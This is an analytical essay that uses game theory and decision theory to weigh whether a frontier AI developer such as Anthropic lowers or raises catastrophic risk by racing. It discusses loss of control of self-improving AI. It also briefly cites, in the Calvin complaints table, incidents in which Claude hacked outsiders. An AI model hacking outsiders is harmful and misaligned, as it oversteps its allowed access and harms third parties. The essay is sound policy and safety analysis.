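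The post lists several ways it could be wrong. Investors and business customers might prefer safer companies, or safety measures might take little time. The evidence so far favours these doubts, since caution has not ruined Anthropic. Axios reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI, and that its models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks. But the post's prediction is about a period when safety measures are a greater burden than they are now.

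Laws bind even companies that would never have copied Anthropic's safety practices voluntarily. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says the company played a key role when AI regulation was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for *b*, although the law had other backers and might have passed without Anthropic's support.

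The same influence can also be used to weaken regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, recalls that Anthropic has long justified being at the frontier partly by the influence this gives it in Washington. He judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal, and thinks it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. The draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law.

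Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state law only with a very strong federal standard, and that the draft's risk threshold came directly from California law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his reply and disputes it point by point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. A draft that never becomes law does little direct harm. But the episode shows that *b* can be negative, since legislators may settle for rules that are too weak if a trusted company proposes them.

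### Does another developer speed up the others?

Anthropic concedes in the same February report that it may add to the danger by helping its rivals. They can train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can also benefit from leaks or learn from Anthropic's models how to improve their own. By showing that AI is profitable and reserving huge quantities of chips, Anthropic also encourages others to invest and chip makers to expand. The rivals that benefit may not have comparable safeguards.

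Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports about $800 billion in chip contracts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. These figures overstate *a*, because if Anthropic did not exist, some of that money and many of those chips would have gone to OpenAI or Google. In the short run, rivals can't use the chips Anthropic has reserved, but over several years the extra demand probably means more chips for everybody.

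The effect on release schedules is harder to judge. The clearest example of one release speeding up another is ChatGPT, which alarmed Google in late 2022 and led it to release its own chatbot within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding back the first Claude. This shows that the effect can be strong, but also that one company's restraint did not prevent the race. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting security flaws, four months after Mythos went on general release. Such a short gap is consistent with either copying or independent progress.

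The effect on talent is just as ambiguous. A reputation for safety can attract people to work that speeds AI up, as it did with Coxon, who worked on pretraining. But he came from another frontier developer, so his move did not add anyone to the race.

Even the sign of *a* is open to dispute. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. Acceleration leaves less time for research on models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But it might also preserve the democracies' lead, or bring powerful AI while people still train it with today's relatively safe methods and before computing power is most plentiful. Someone who finds these possible benefits decisive could set *a* below zero. That position is difficult for Anthropic to hold now, because in September Amodei asked the whole industry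 to slow down.

The February report nonetheless concludes that Anthropic's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", though it adds the caveat that acceleration is hard to analyse. It does not estimate *a* or *b*. Its conclusion depends mostly on the judgement that the risks from Anthropic's models at the time were low, and it says its account of the benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. By September, Amodei's warnings suggested that the risks were rising.

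### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on X that Anthropic's defence of its draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Two days later Amodei replied on X with nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces both lists. Sorting the items by the part of the calculation they affect shows how much the two men were talking about different things.

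| Mainly affects | Amodei's costly choices | Calvin's complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of rivals (*a*) | Delaying Mythos; supporting export controls; refusing to sell to companies based in China | A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research; the comment "you can't do safety from second place" |
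| Anthropic's own care (*k*) | Strict biological safeguards; a clash with the US Department of War | Dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal deployment; a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders |
| Others' practice (*b*) | Work on SB 53; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; detailed risk reports and model documentation | The leaked draft bill |

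Amodei's ninth item, a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund, doesn't clearly belong in any row.

He dismissed Calvin's first four items, about chips, computing power and AI research, as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have better handled the letter, the comment about second place and the draft bill, and he took responsibility for them.

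The delay to Mythos is his most impressive example. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the models in February but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A company that cared only about winning would be very unlikely to delay a release for this reason.

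Amodei also claimed that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two lists have no common unit. A large sacrifice by Anthropic is good evidence of its sincerity and some evidence of a lower *k*. It is poor evidence of *b*, because a precaution that no rival copies leaves the rivals as dangerous as before. Amodei also wrote that many of the things Calvin objects to follow from Anthropic's basic strategy of leading from the frontier. If so, the strategy that produces *b* also produces *a*, and examples of good influence cannot settle the matter on their own.

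### Other uses of the same people, and the developer's own estimate

The calculation compares Anthropic's presence with its absence, as if its staff and money would otherwise do nothing. Taking part has to lower the risk more than the best alternative use of those resources would. If the same people could lower the total risk by one percentage point in a government institute or an independent testing organisation, staying out would leave a risk of 19%, which is lower than the 19.5% in the more favourable of the two examples.

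Investors put money into Anthropic in the hope of a return, and most of it would more likely have gone to another AI company than to a testing laboratory. The objection is stronger when applied to the people who work there. Anthropic says there are many other ways to have a positive impact, and that it doesn't want to put keeping its position above everything else. But if the company closed, a good number of its engineers would probably join OpenAI or Google, and much of whatever it has done to speed up the field could not be undone. Someone could therefore think that the founders should not have started Anthropic in 2021 and still think that the company should not close in 2026.

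The developer also estimates its own carefulness. In the example with *b* at 2 points, raising *k* from 15% to 18% pushes the total back up to 20.25%. The developer would still be safer than its rivals, but not by enough to make up for speeding them along. If it underestimated *k* by those three points, it would mistake a harmful decision for a good one.

Anthropic can reply that outsiders don't have to take its word, because they can see the sacrifices it has made, read its risk reports and check some of its safeguards. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about the company, grants that its safety culture is relatively strong, though he thinks it is still inadequate. This is useful evidence that *k* is below *r*, but it doesn't show how far below. Outsiders can also judge how Anthropic handles today's models much better than they can judge what it would do with a system it could barely understand.

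### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether spreading safer practice helps at all. They imagine a climber who asks for chalk to improve her grip on a cliff she cannot climb. The chalk would let her get higher before she falls, so giving it to her would turn a painful fall into a fatal one.

Their argument about AI has the same form. At some point AI is bound to fail disastrously, which they suggest defining as causing at least 10,000 deaths. The more capable the system is when this first happens, the worse the expected outcome for the world. Safeguards delay that failure, which gives systems time to become more capable. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, so nobody should add the safeguards. If this is right, *b* has the wrong sign, and a developer that teaches its rivals to prevent small accidents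 is helping to cause a larger one.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safeguards depend on people and equipment that make mistakes, and each step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, safety would sometimes fall behind, and a later lapse would involve a more powerful system.

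They are no more hopeful about limiting the damage when a failure comes, since that relies on the same fallible people, and harm is usually harder to undo than to prevent. They also don't think the lessons a first failure might teach would help much, because their argument would apply again to the next system, and an appearance of safety could attract money and bring the final disaster closer. This last point is much the same as the worry about *a*.

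The argument's weakest point is its assumption that failure is certain. Even if safeguards triple the harm of the first failure, they reduce the expected harm if they lower its probability from certainty to below one in three. The probability would have to fall much further if the choice were between an accident that kills thousands and one that kills everybody, so the argument keeps some force for anyone who thinks that extinction is possible and perfect control is not.

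The argument also depends on a small early failure leading to a better future than a large late one. It does in the cliff analogy, because a low fall ends the climb. But developers could keep building after a small AI accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident, and still reach the large failure. That incident did have some of the effect the argument requires. Mowshowitz thinks it shifted the balance in the debate over how high the law should set its risk thresholds. If small accidents lead to strict rules, preventing them makes those rules less likely, and a developer ought to subtract that harm from *b*. Even so, the argument doesn't support building more capable systems with fewer safeguards, because a developer can also avoid the worse failure by not building the more capable system.

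## Why rivals race even when the catastrophe would be shared

Each frontier developer can cite the others as its reason for continuing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how developers that all fear the same catastrophe might still race towards it, and under what conditions they would not.

### Two games that look alike

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer gives an example with two developers, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement (Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other, but each attempt does an expected 0.75 of damage to both. In each cell of the table, the first number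 is your result and the second is your rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **You hold back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If your rival races, you lose 0.5 by racing and 0.75 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you gain 0.25 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, so you both race and each lose 0.5, when you would have lost nothing if you had both held back.

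In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back as long as the other side does too. Conitzer produces such a game by doubling the damage to 1.5 and assuming that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. That assumption would be true if self-improving AI either always escapes control or never does, and nobody yet knows which.

| Assurance game | Rival races | Rival holds back |
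|---|---|---|
| **You race** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **You hold back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Here you have no reason to race if your rival holds back, because racing would lower your payoff from 0 to −0.5. But if your rival races, the danger exists anyway, so you may as well race too and collect the benefit. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers hold back and one in which both race. In each, neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back, but each has to be confident that the other will too.

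Conitzer compares rival AI companies to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. It would be crazy for both to light candles, but they might do so out of habit if they had always burned tiny ones and the shop now sold only large ones. AI companies likewise got used to pushing ahead when their systems were less dangerous.

Which game the developers are in depends on how much damage a catastrophe would do, not just on whether they fear one. If the damage is 1.5 and the risks of two attempts add up, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If the damage is only 0.25, both developers are better off racing.

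Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

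(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and an assurance game if *c* is larger. Suppose that first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Accelerating then gains it 15, so a shared cost above 15 makes mutual restraint stable. The facts that matter are how much better it is to come first than second, how much speed improves the odds, and how much damage the hurry does.

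*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, gives the threshold as a probability. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the winner has a 10% chance of losing control. If losing control is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. In a comment, its author adds that if the loser's system could also cause the disaster, holding back might be best whatever the rival did.

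Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face this kind of trust problem. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, then racing to build it also risks a great-power war and a loss of control.

These examples treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one side lead and find conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states a similar result. In that game, the unsafe move always gives a better result in the current round, but two safe players do better over the whole race if the risk that unsafe players can build up exceeds about 13%.

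### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also stay in the race and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

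A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

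*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

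In this example, if teams know their own capability, or everybody's, the risk rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how many precautions it can take.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability, then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from about 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five.

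Enmity has a larger effect. In the example with two teams that know nothing about capabilities, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 makes both choose total safety, and the risk disappears. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so in this model a worse catastrophe makes rivals more careful. A developer that thinks extinction is far worse than losing to a rival should therefore have a low *e*. Fear of authoritarian states may justify a high *e* towards them, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could justify one towards OpenAI.

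### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the one that deploys first takes nearly the whole prize. The prize is worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, and the system turns out to be aligned with probability *π*. If it is not, both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. Leaving aside the small share of the prize that Tan allows the follower, the results are:

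- for the leader, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's result is above zero, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this region expects to lose by deploying but does so because following would be worse.

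If *I* is 10, *π* is 80% and *D* is 200 (illustrative numbers, not Tan's), a player will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, even though deploying is worthwhile only once the prize reaches 62.5. With a prize of 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40, while both would have 0 if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe were five times worse, the leader would expect −170 and the follower −200, so moving first would still be better by 30. The trigger would stay at 12.5 while the upper threshold rose to 262.5, so the worse catastrophe would widen the suicide region.

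The algebra is right, but the result depends on strong assumptions. Tan assumes that the players are equally careful and have the same amount to lose, and that the winner takes nearly everything. Most importantly, Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't, so a player compares leading only with following, not with a world in which nobody deploys. In the RAND model, the shared harm also drops out of the decision if the rival is already accelerating, but it counts in full if the rival is holding back.

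The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because a player that loses control of its AI gets no prize. If *π* falls from 80% to 40%, the trigger doubles from 12.5 to 25. A developer that honestly doubts whether it can control its system therefore has some reason to hesitate, even in Tan's model. This also weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race. Tan treats such an accident as evidence about the severity of ruin, but it would also be evidence about its probability.

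### Where the cancellation fails

Tan also considers players that differ in safety. The advantage of moving first is then

*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival)),

and *D* cancels only if the two probabilities are equal. The next table keeps the numbers from the example and changes one assumption at a time. A negative number means that it is better to hold back.

| Situation | Advantage of moving first if *D* is 200 | If *D* is 1,000 |
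|---|---|---|
| Both systems are 80% safe | 30 | 30 |
| Yours is 70% safe, the rival's 80% | 5 | −75 |
| Yours is 80% safe now, but the rival would wait until its own was 90% safe | 10 | −70 |
| Both are 80% safe, and the rival deploys even if you move first | −10 | −138 |
| Yours is 90% safe, the rival's 80% | 55 | 135 |

A larger catastrophe does deter a developer if its system is riskier than its rival's, or if the rival would take longer and use the time for safety research. The second case doesn't arise in Tan's model because, although safety improves with time, the leader and follower are always compared at the same moment.

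The row in which the rival deploys anyway assumes that the two systems fail independently, so a second system raises the chance of ruin from 20% to 36%. Moving first is then a mistake even if the first mover keeps the whole prize. This case seems closer to the present industry than Tan's assumption of an AGI powerful enough to end the contest, since no company's release has yet stopped the others from releasing theirs.

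The last row is the "better us than others" argument. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the example, a developer that believes it is ten percentage points safer than its rival would deploy even a system with no economic value, just to be first. If both developers believe this about themselves, both will rush even though at least one of them is wrong.

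In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether companies could slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms can speed up, pause and resume at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of what safety research can handle, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the risk is high enough only pacing is. A leader that pauses lowers its own risk of disaster, and a rival that catches up then has the same reason to pause.

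This result is encouraging because it holds even though the firms care only about profit, but it requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of rivals raised the risk, but the teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while the rival is far from being able to deploy, but says it could set off a sprint once a lagging player sees that the leader is close.

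### How much is winning worth?

All these models depend on how valuable it is to come first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people who favour racing overestimate this value, and that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They write mainly about states. They use four payoff tables, which can be combined into one because the two sides are symmetrical. Only the order of the numbers in each row is meant to matter.

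| | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. The bottom row is an assurance game.

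The dangers in the second row include a preventive war and the misuse of an AI that works as intended, so solving alignment would not remove them all. Racing also undermines safety research. Tests that reveal a dangerous model do little to help a developer that feels unable to stop because of its rivals, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

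The third row rests on doubts about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let the winner dominate everybody else. A small lead might not be enough. Military strength also depends on making large numbers of weapons, which even a very capable AI could not do overnight. A large lead would be hard to keep, since rivals can train on a leader's outputs or steal the model itself, and AI companies' security was not good enough to stop a determined state. A state that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Extremely rapid self-improvement by an AI might create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of that AI.

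These are good reasons to doubt that winning would be decisive, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of them conclusive. The fourth row of their table needs more support than they give it. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the ground that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. This assumes that states can verify and enforce their agreements. Without the increase, racing alone and mutual restraint tie in the table.

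They allow that the case for racing is strongest when a rival is certain to race no matter what you do. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and racing might at least prevent the rival from dominating you. In every row of the table, racing is the better reply to a racing rival, with a payoff of 1 or 2 rather than 0. But they take no position on this case, partly because extinction might be much worse than domination, which could make not racing the better reply.

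They reply instead that the case is unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and one that sees you holding back has less reason to. They also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of staff between labs. That denial is harder to defend for companies in late 2026, given the size of Anthropic's chip contracts. But holding back could still influence rivals, as they argue, because even a company that is already racing may slow down if the others do.

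### What this does to the developer's argument

A developer that fears catastrophe may still race because, in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, racing is the best reply to a rival that is sure to race. In either game, developers can all reason correctly in this way and reach a result that each considers worse than mutual restraint.

A developer's best response depends on which game it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would break an agreement to slow down as soon as it could get away with it, so the agreement needs enforcement. In an assurance game, it would want to keep the agreement as long as the others did, so it needs only good evidence that they are. It can therefore promise much more easily to hold back if others do. The more seriously a developer takes its own warnings, the more likely it is to be in an assurance game. Hubinger's 10% measures something slightly different,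 but if it were the chance that the winner loses control, it would meet the LessWrong post's threshold for anyone who thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

The claim that "others will do it anyway" is most clearly self-fulfilling in an assurance game, where each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Developers that reason alike may be linked even more closely, if each one's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

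The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor excuse for a company that says it acts for humanity's sake, because the players in it act only for themselves. In Conitzer's example, a developer that starts self-improvement gains 1 but does 0.75 of damage to each side, which lowers their combined payoff by 0.5 whatever the rival does. A developer that cared about its rival's losses as much as its own would hold back even if its rival didn't. In the assurance game, such a developer could still justify joining a rival that was already racing, because a second attempt adds no danger. To defend racing on humanity's behalf, a developer therefore has to show that its own work adds very little to the total risk or reduces it. The game tables can't be used to show this, because they take the size of the risk as given.

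## What changes when every developer reasons the same way

A developer that continues because it expects its rivals to continue gives them the same reason to do so. If they all reason this way, each correctly predicts that the others will continue, but only because they all hold the same belief.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, bring this objection against an imaginary company, OpenMind, which builds computer copies of human brains. Its first success, Emma, is very probably conscious, and to make her safe the company deceives her, confines her and deletes many versions of her. OpenMind could argue that if it took the time to treat her well, less ethical rivals would win the market and minds like hers would fare worse. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company acted on it, they would create much of the competition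 that each of them fears. They admit that this may not be a decisive objection, since the ethics of technological races is difficult, but they think the leading company has a special duty not to intensify such a race.

The analogy with losing control is imperfect because OpenMind is certain to harm Emma, mostly for other people's benefit, whereas a developer that may lose control of its AI imposes a risk on everyone, including its own staff and its rivals. A risk may be easier to excuse than a certain wrong. But because the developer's rivals share the danger, they have a selfish reason to slow down that OpenMind's rivals lack, so the developer has less excuse for assuming that they won't.

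A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. In a bank run, a depositor who withdraws her savings because everyone else is withdrawing theirs is right about what the others are doing, and leaving her money in would not save the bank. A developer can likewise reply that its restraint may not change what other developers do. When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. However, a bank has thousands of depositors, while there are only a few frontier developers and they watch one another closely, so one developer's restraint may have more influence than one depositor's.

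The effect of a pause also depends on which developer pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, only the leader pauses, and the firm that is behind always races until it catches up. If a rival keeps racing after the leader pauses, that does not prove the pause has failed. The risk of disaster in their model depends only on the more advanced firm, so a pause by the firm behind does not lower it. This supports the idea that the front runner has a special duty, and it gives a company in third place a fairly good excuse for not pausing.

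The objection applies most strongly to people who assume their rivals won't change course. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders hear this kind of talk too. If they believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be subjugated, they have every reason to catch up. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet adds, in *ai as a trojan horse race*, that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed is in their interest. Anyone who assumes it is will probably not try to persuade them to slow down, and so will not find out whether persuasion would have worked.

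### Choosing alongside a double

The reply that one developer's restraint may not change what other developers do assumes that a choice matters to rivals only if it influences them. Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption is true.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. The twins know they reason the same way, but neither can affect what the other does.

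In causal decision theory, an agent compares what her possible acts would cause and holds everything else fixed, including her twin's choice. Defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

In evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her twin probably had too, so she cooperates. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, she treats her decision as the output of a procedure that her twin also follows. The procedure gives both of them the same answer, so she cooperates as well.

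Evidential and functional reasoners disagree when a correlation comes from something other than shared reasoning. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a hidden lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. On the standard evidential view, an agent should refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on her reasoning. Two AI developers might similarly both race because the same investors are pressing them. One developer's decision to race would then be evidence about the other's, but if it stopped, the investors would still press its rival. Only an evidential reasoner would treat that correlation as a reason to stop.

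Lewis (1979) defends the causal answer in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He thinks it is rational to defect even if the players are certain to decide alike, because your choice does not affect whether your partner betrays you. Critics ask why people who follow this advice end up poorer. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million dollars either awaits you already or does not, so you never had a choice between taking it and leaving it. Leslie (1991) answers that you can "quasi-cause" what your double does. He grants that this is not true causation but thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

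In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that players should cooperate because valid reasoning, like arithmetic, gives everyone in the same position the same answer. He calls players "superrational" if they all know this about one another. Such players need only ask which choice would be best if everybody made it.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each chose a single move, cooperate or defect, to play against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. He hoped that all of them would cooperate and earn $57 each. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

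### How alike are the developers?

Suppose that a joint pause is worth 3 to a developer, racing alone 4, a race between both 1, and pausing alone 0. If *m* is the chance that the rival's choice matches the developer's own, then:

- pausing is worth 3 × *m* + 0 × (1 − *m*), or 3*m*
- racing is worth 1 × *m* + 4 × (1 − *m*), or 4 − 3*m*

Pausing is better once *m* exceeds two thirds. When *m* is 80%, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 1.6. A causal reasoner rejects this calculation, because racing is worth one more than pausing whichever choice the rival makes. The threshold depends on the payoffs and can be much lower. Lewis calculates a threshold of 50.05% when a thousand dollars is at stake on one side and a million on the other, so the theories can conflict even when the likeness is poor.

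The chance of a match has to be the same whether the developer pauses or races, and a record of companies making the same choice doesn't establish that. If a rival is 90% likely to race whatever the developer does, a developer that races has a 90% chance of being matched, but one that pauses has only a 10% chance. Pausing is then worth 0.3 and racing 1.3. Pausing is better only if the rival is over 33 percentage points more likely to pause when the developer pauses than when it races.

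The leading developers do seem alike in some ways. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span on 12 September 2026. Their staff move between them, and their leaders often give the same reason for racing. But Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and in late July Altman was telling reporters about the "need to pace it", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. By September each lab knew what the others were saying, so they may have agreed because they influenced one another, and a causal reasoner would count that influence too.

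A developer also gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown for everyone than by pausing alone. Even so, the endorsement was not universal. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Hofstadter's friends also matched each other too rarely for cooperation to be the better choice. Two of them picked at random would have given the same answer only about 56% of the time, and with his payoffs that rate must exceed 71%. The threshold rises with more rivals. If a developer has four, and a pause is worth something only if all of them join it, each needs to match the developer's choice about 76% of the time.

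Arguing that developers are alike is in some tension with arguing that careful developers should build AI before careless ones do. But developers only need to share the same reasoning for racing, and a rival that takes fewer precautions may still do so. Two developers that each race only because they expect the other to are alike in this way, while a rival that races for profit or thinks the danger is imaginary is different.

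Reasoning the same way can also work against restraint. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Pushing pays $100 for certain, while refraining pays $1,000, but only if nobody pushes. As in an assurance game, everyone does best if all refrain. But a player who suspects that one person might waver begins to waver too, realises that the others must be doing the same, and ends up pushing. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks clever people fall into it faster. A little doubt is enough, because pushing pays better on average once each of the other nineteen has about an 11% chance of pushing. Developers that understand races very well could talk themselves into one in the same way.

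### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even developers that cared only about the common good would release too many dangerous systems if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether the step is good. Some members will judge the step too favourably, and any one of them can take it even if all the others decide against it.

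Suppose releasing an AI system has a true value of −1 to the world. Each developer estimates this value with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. A developer therefore releases the system by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If there are *N* developers with independent errors, the chance that all of them hold back is about 0.84^*N*, which falls quickly as *N* grows.

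| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.54 |

None of these developers is biased or reckless, and their estimates are right on average. But one estimate above zero is enough for a release, and with five developers the highest estimate is typically above zero even though the release is harmful. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The developer that goes ahead will tend to be the one most optimistic about control, so its confidence is weak evidence that the system is safe.

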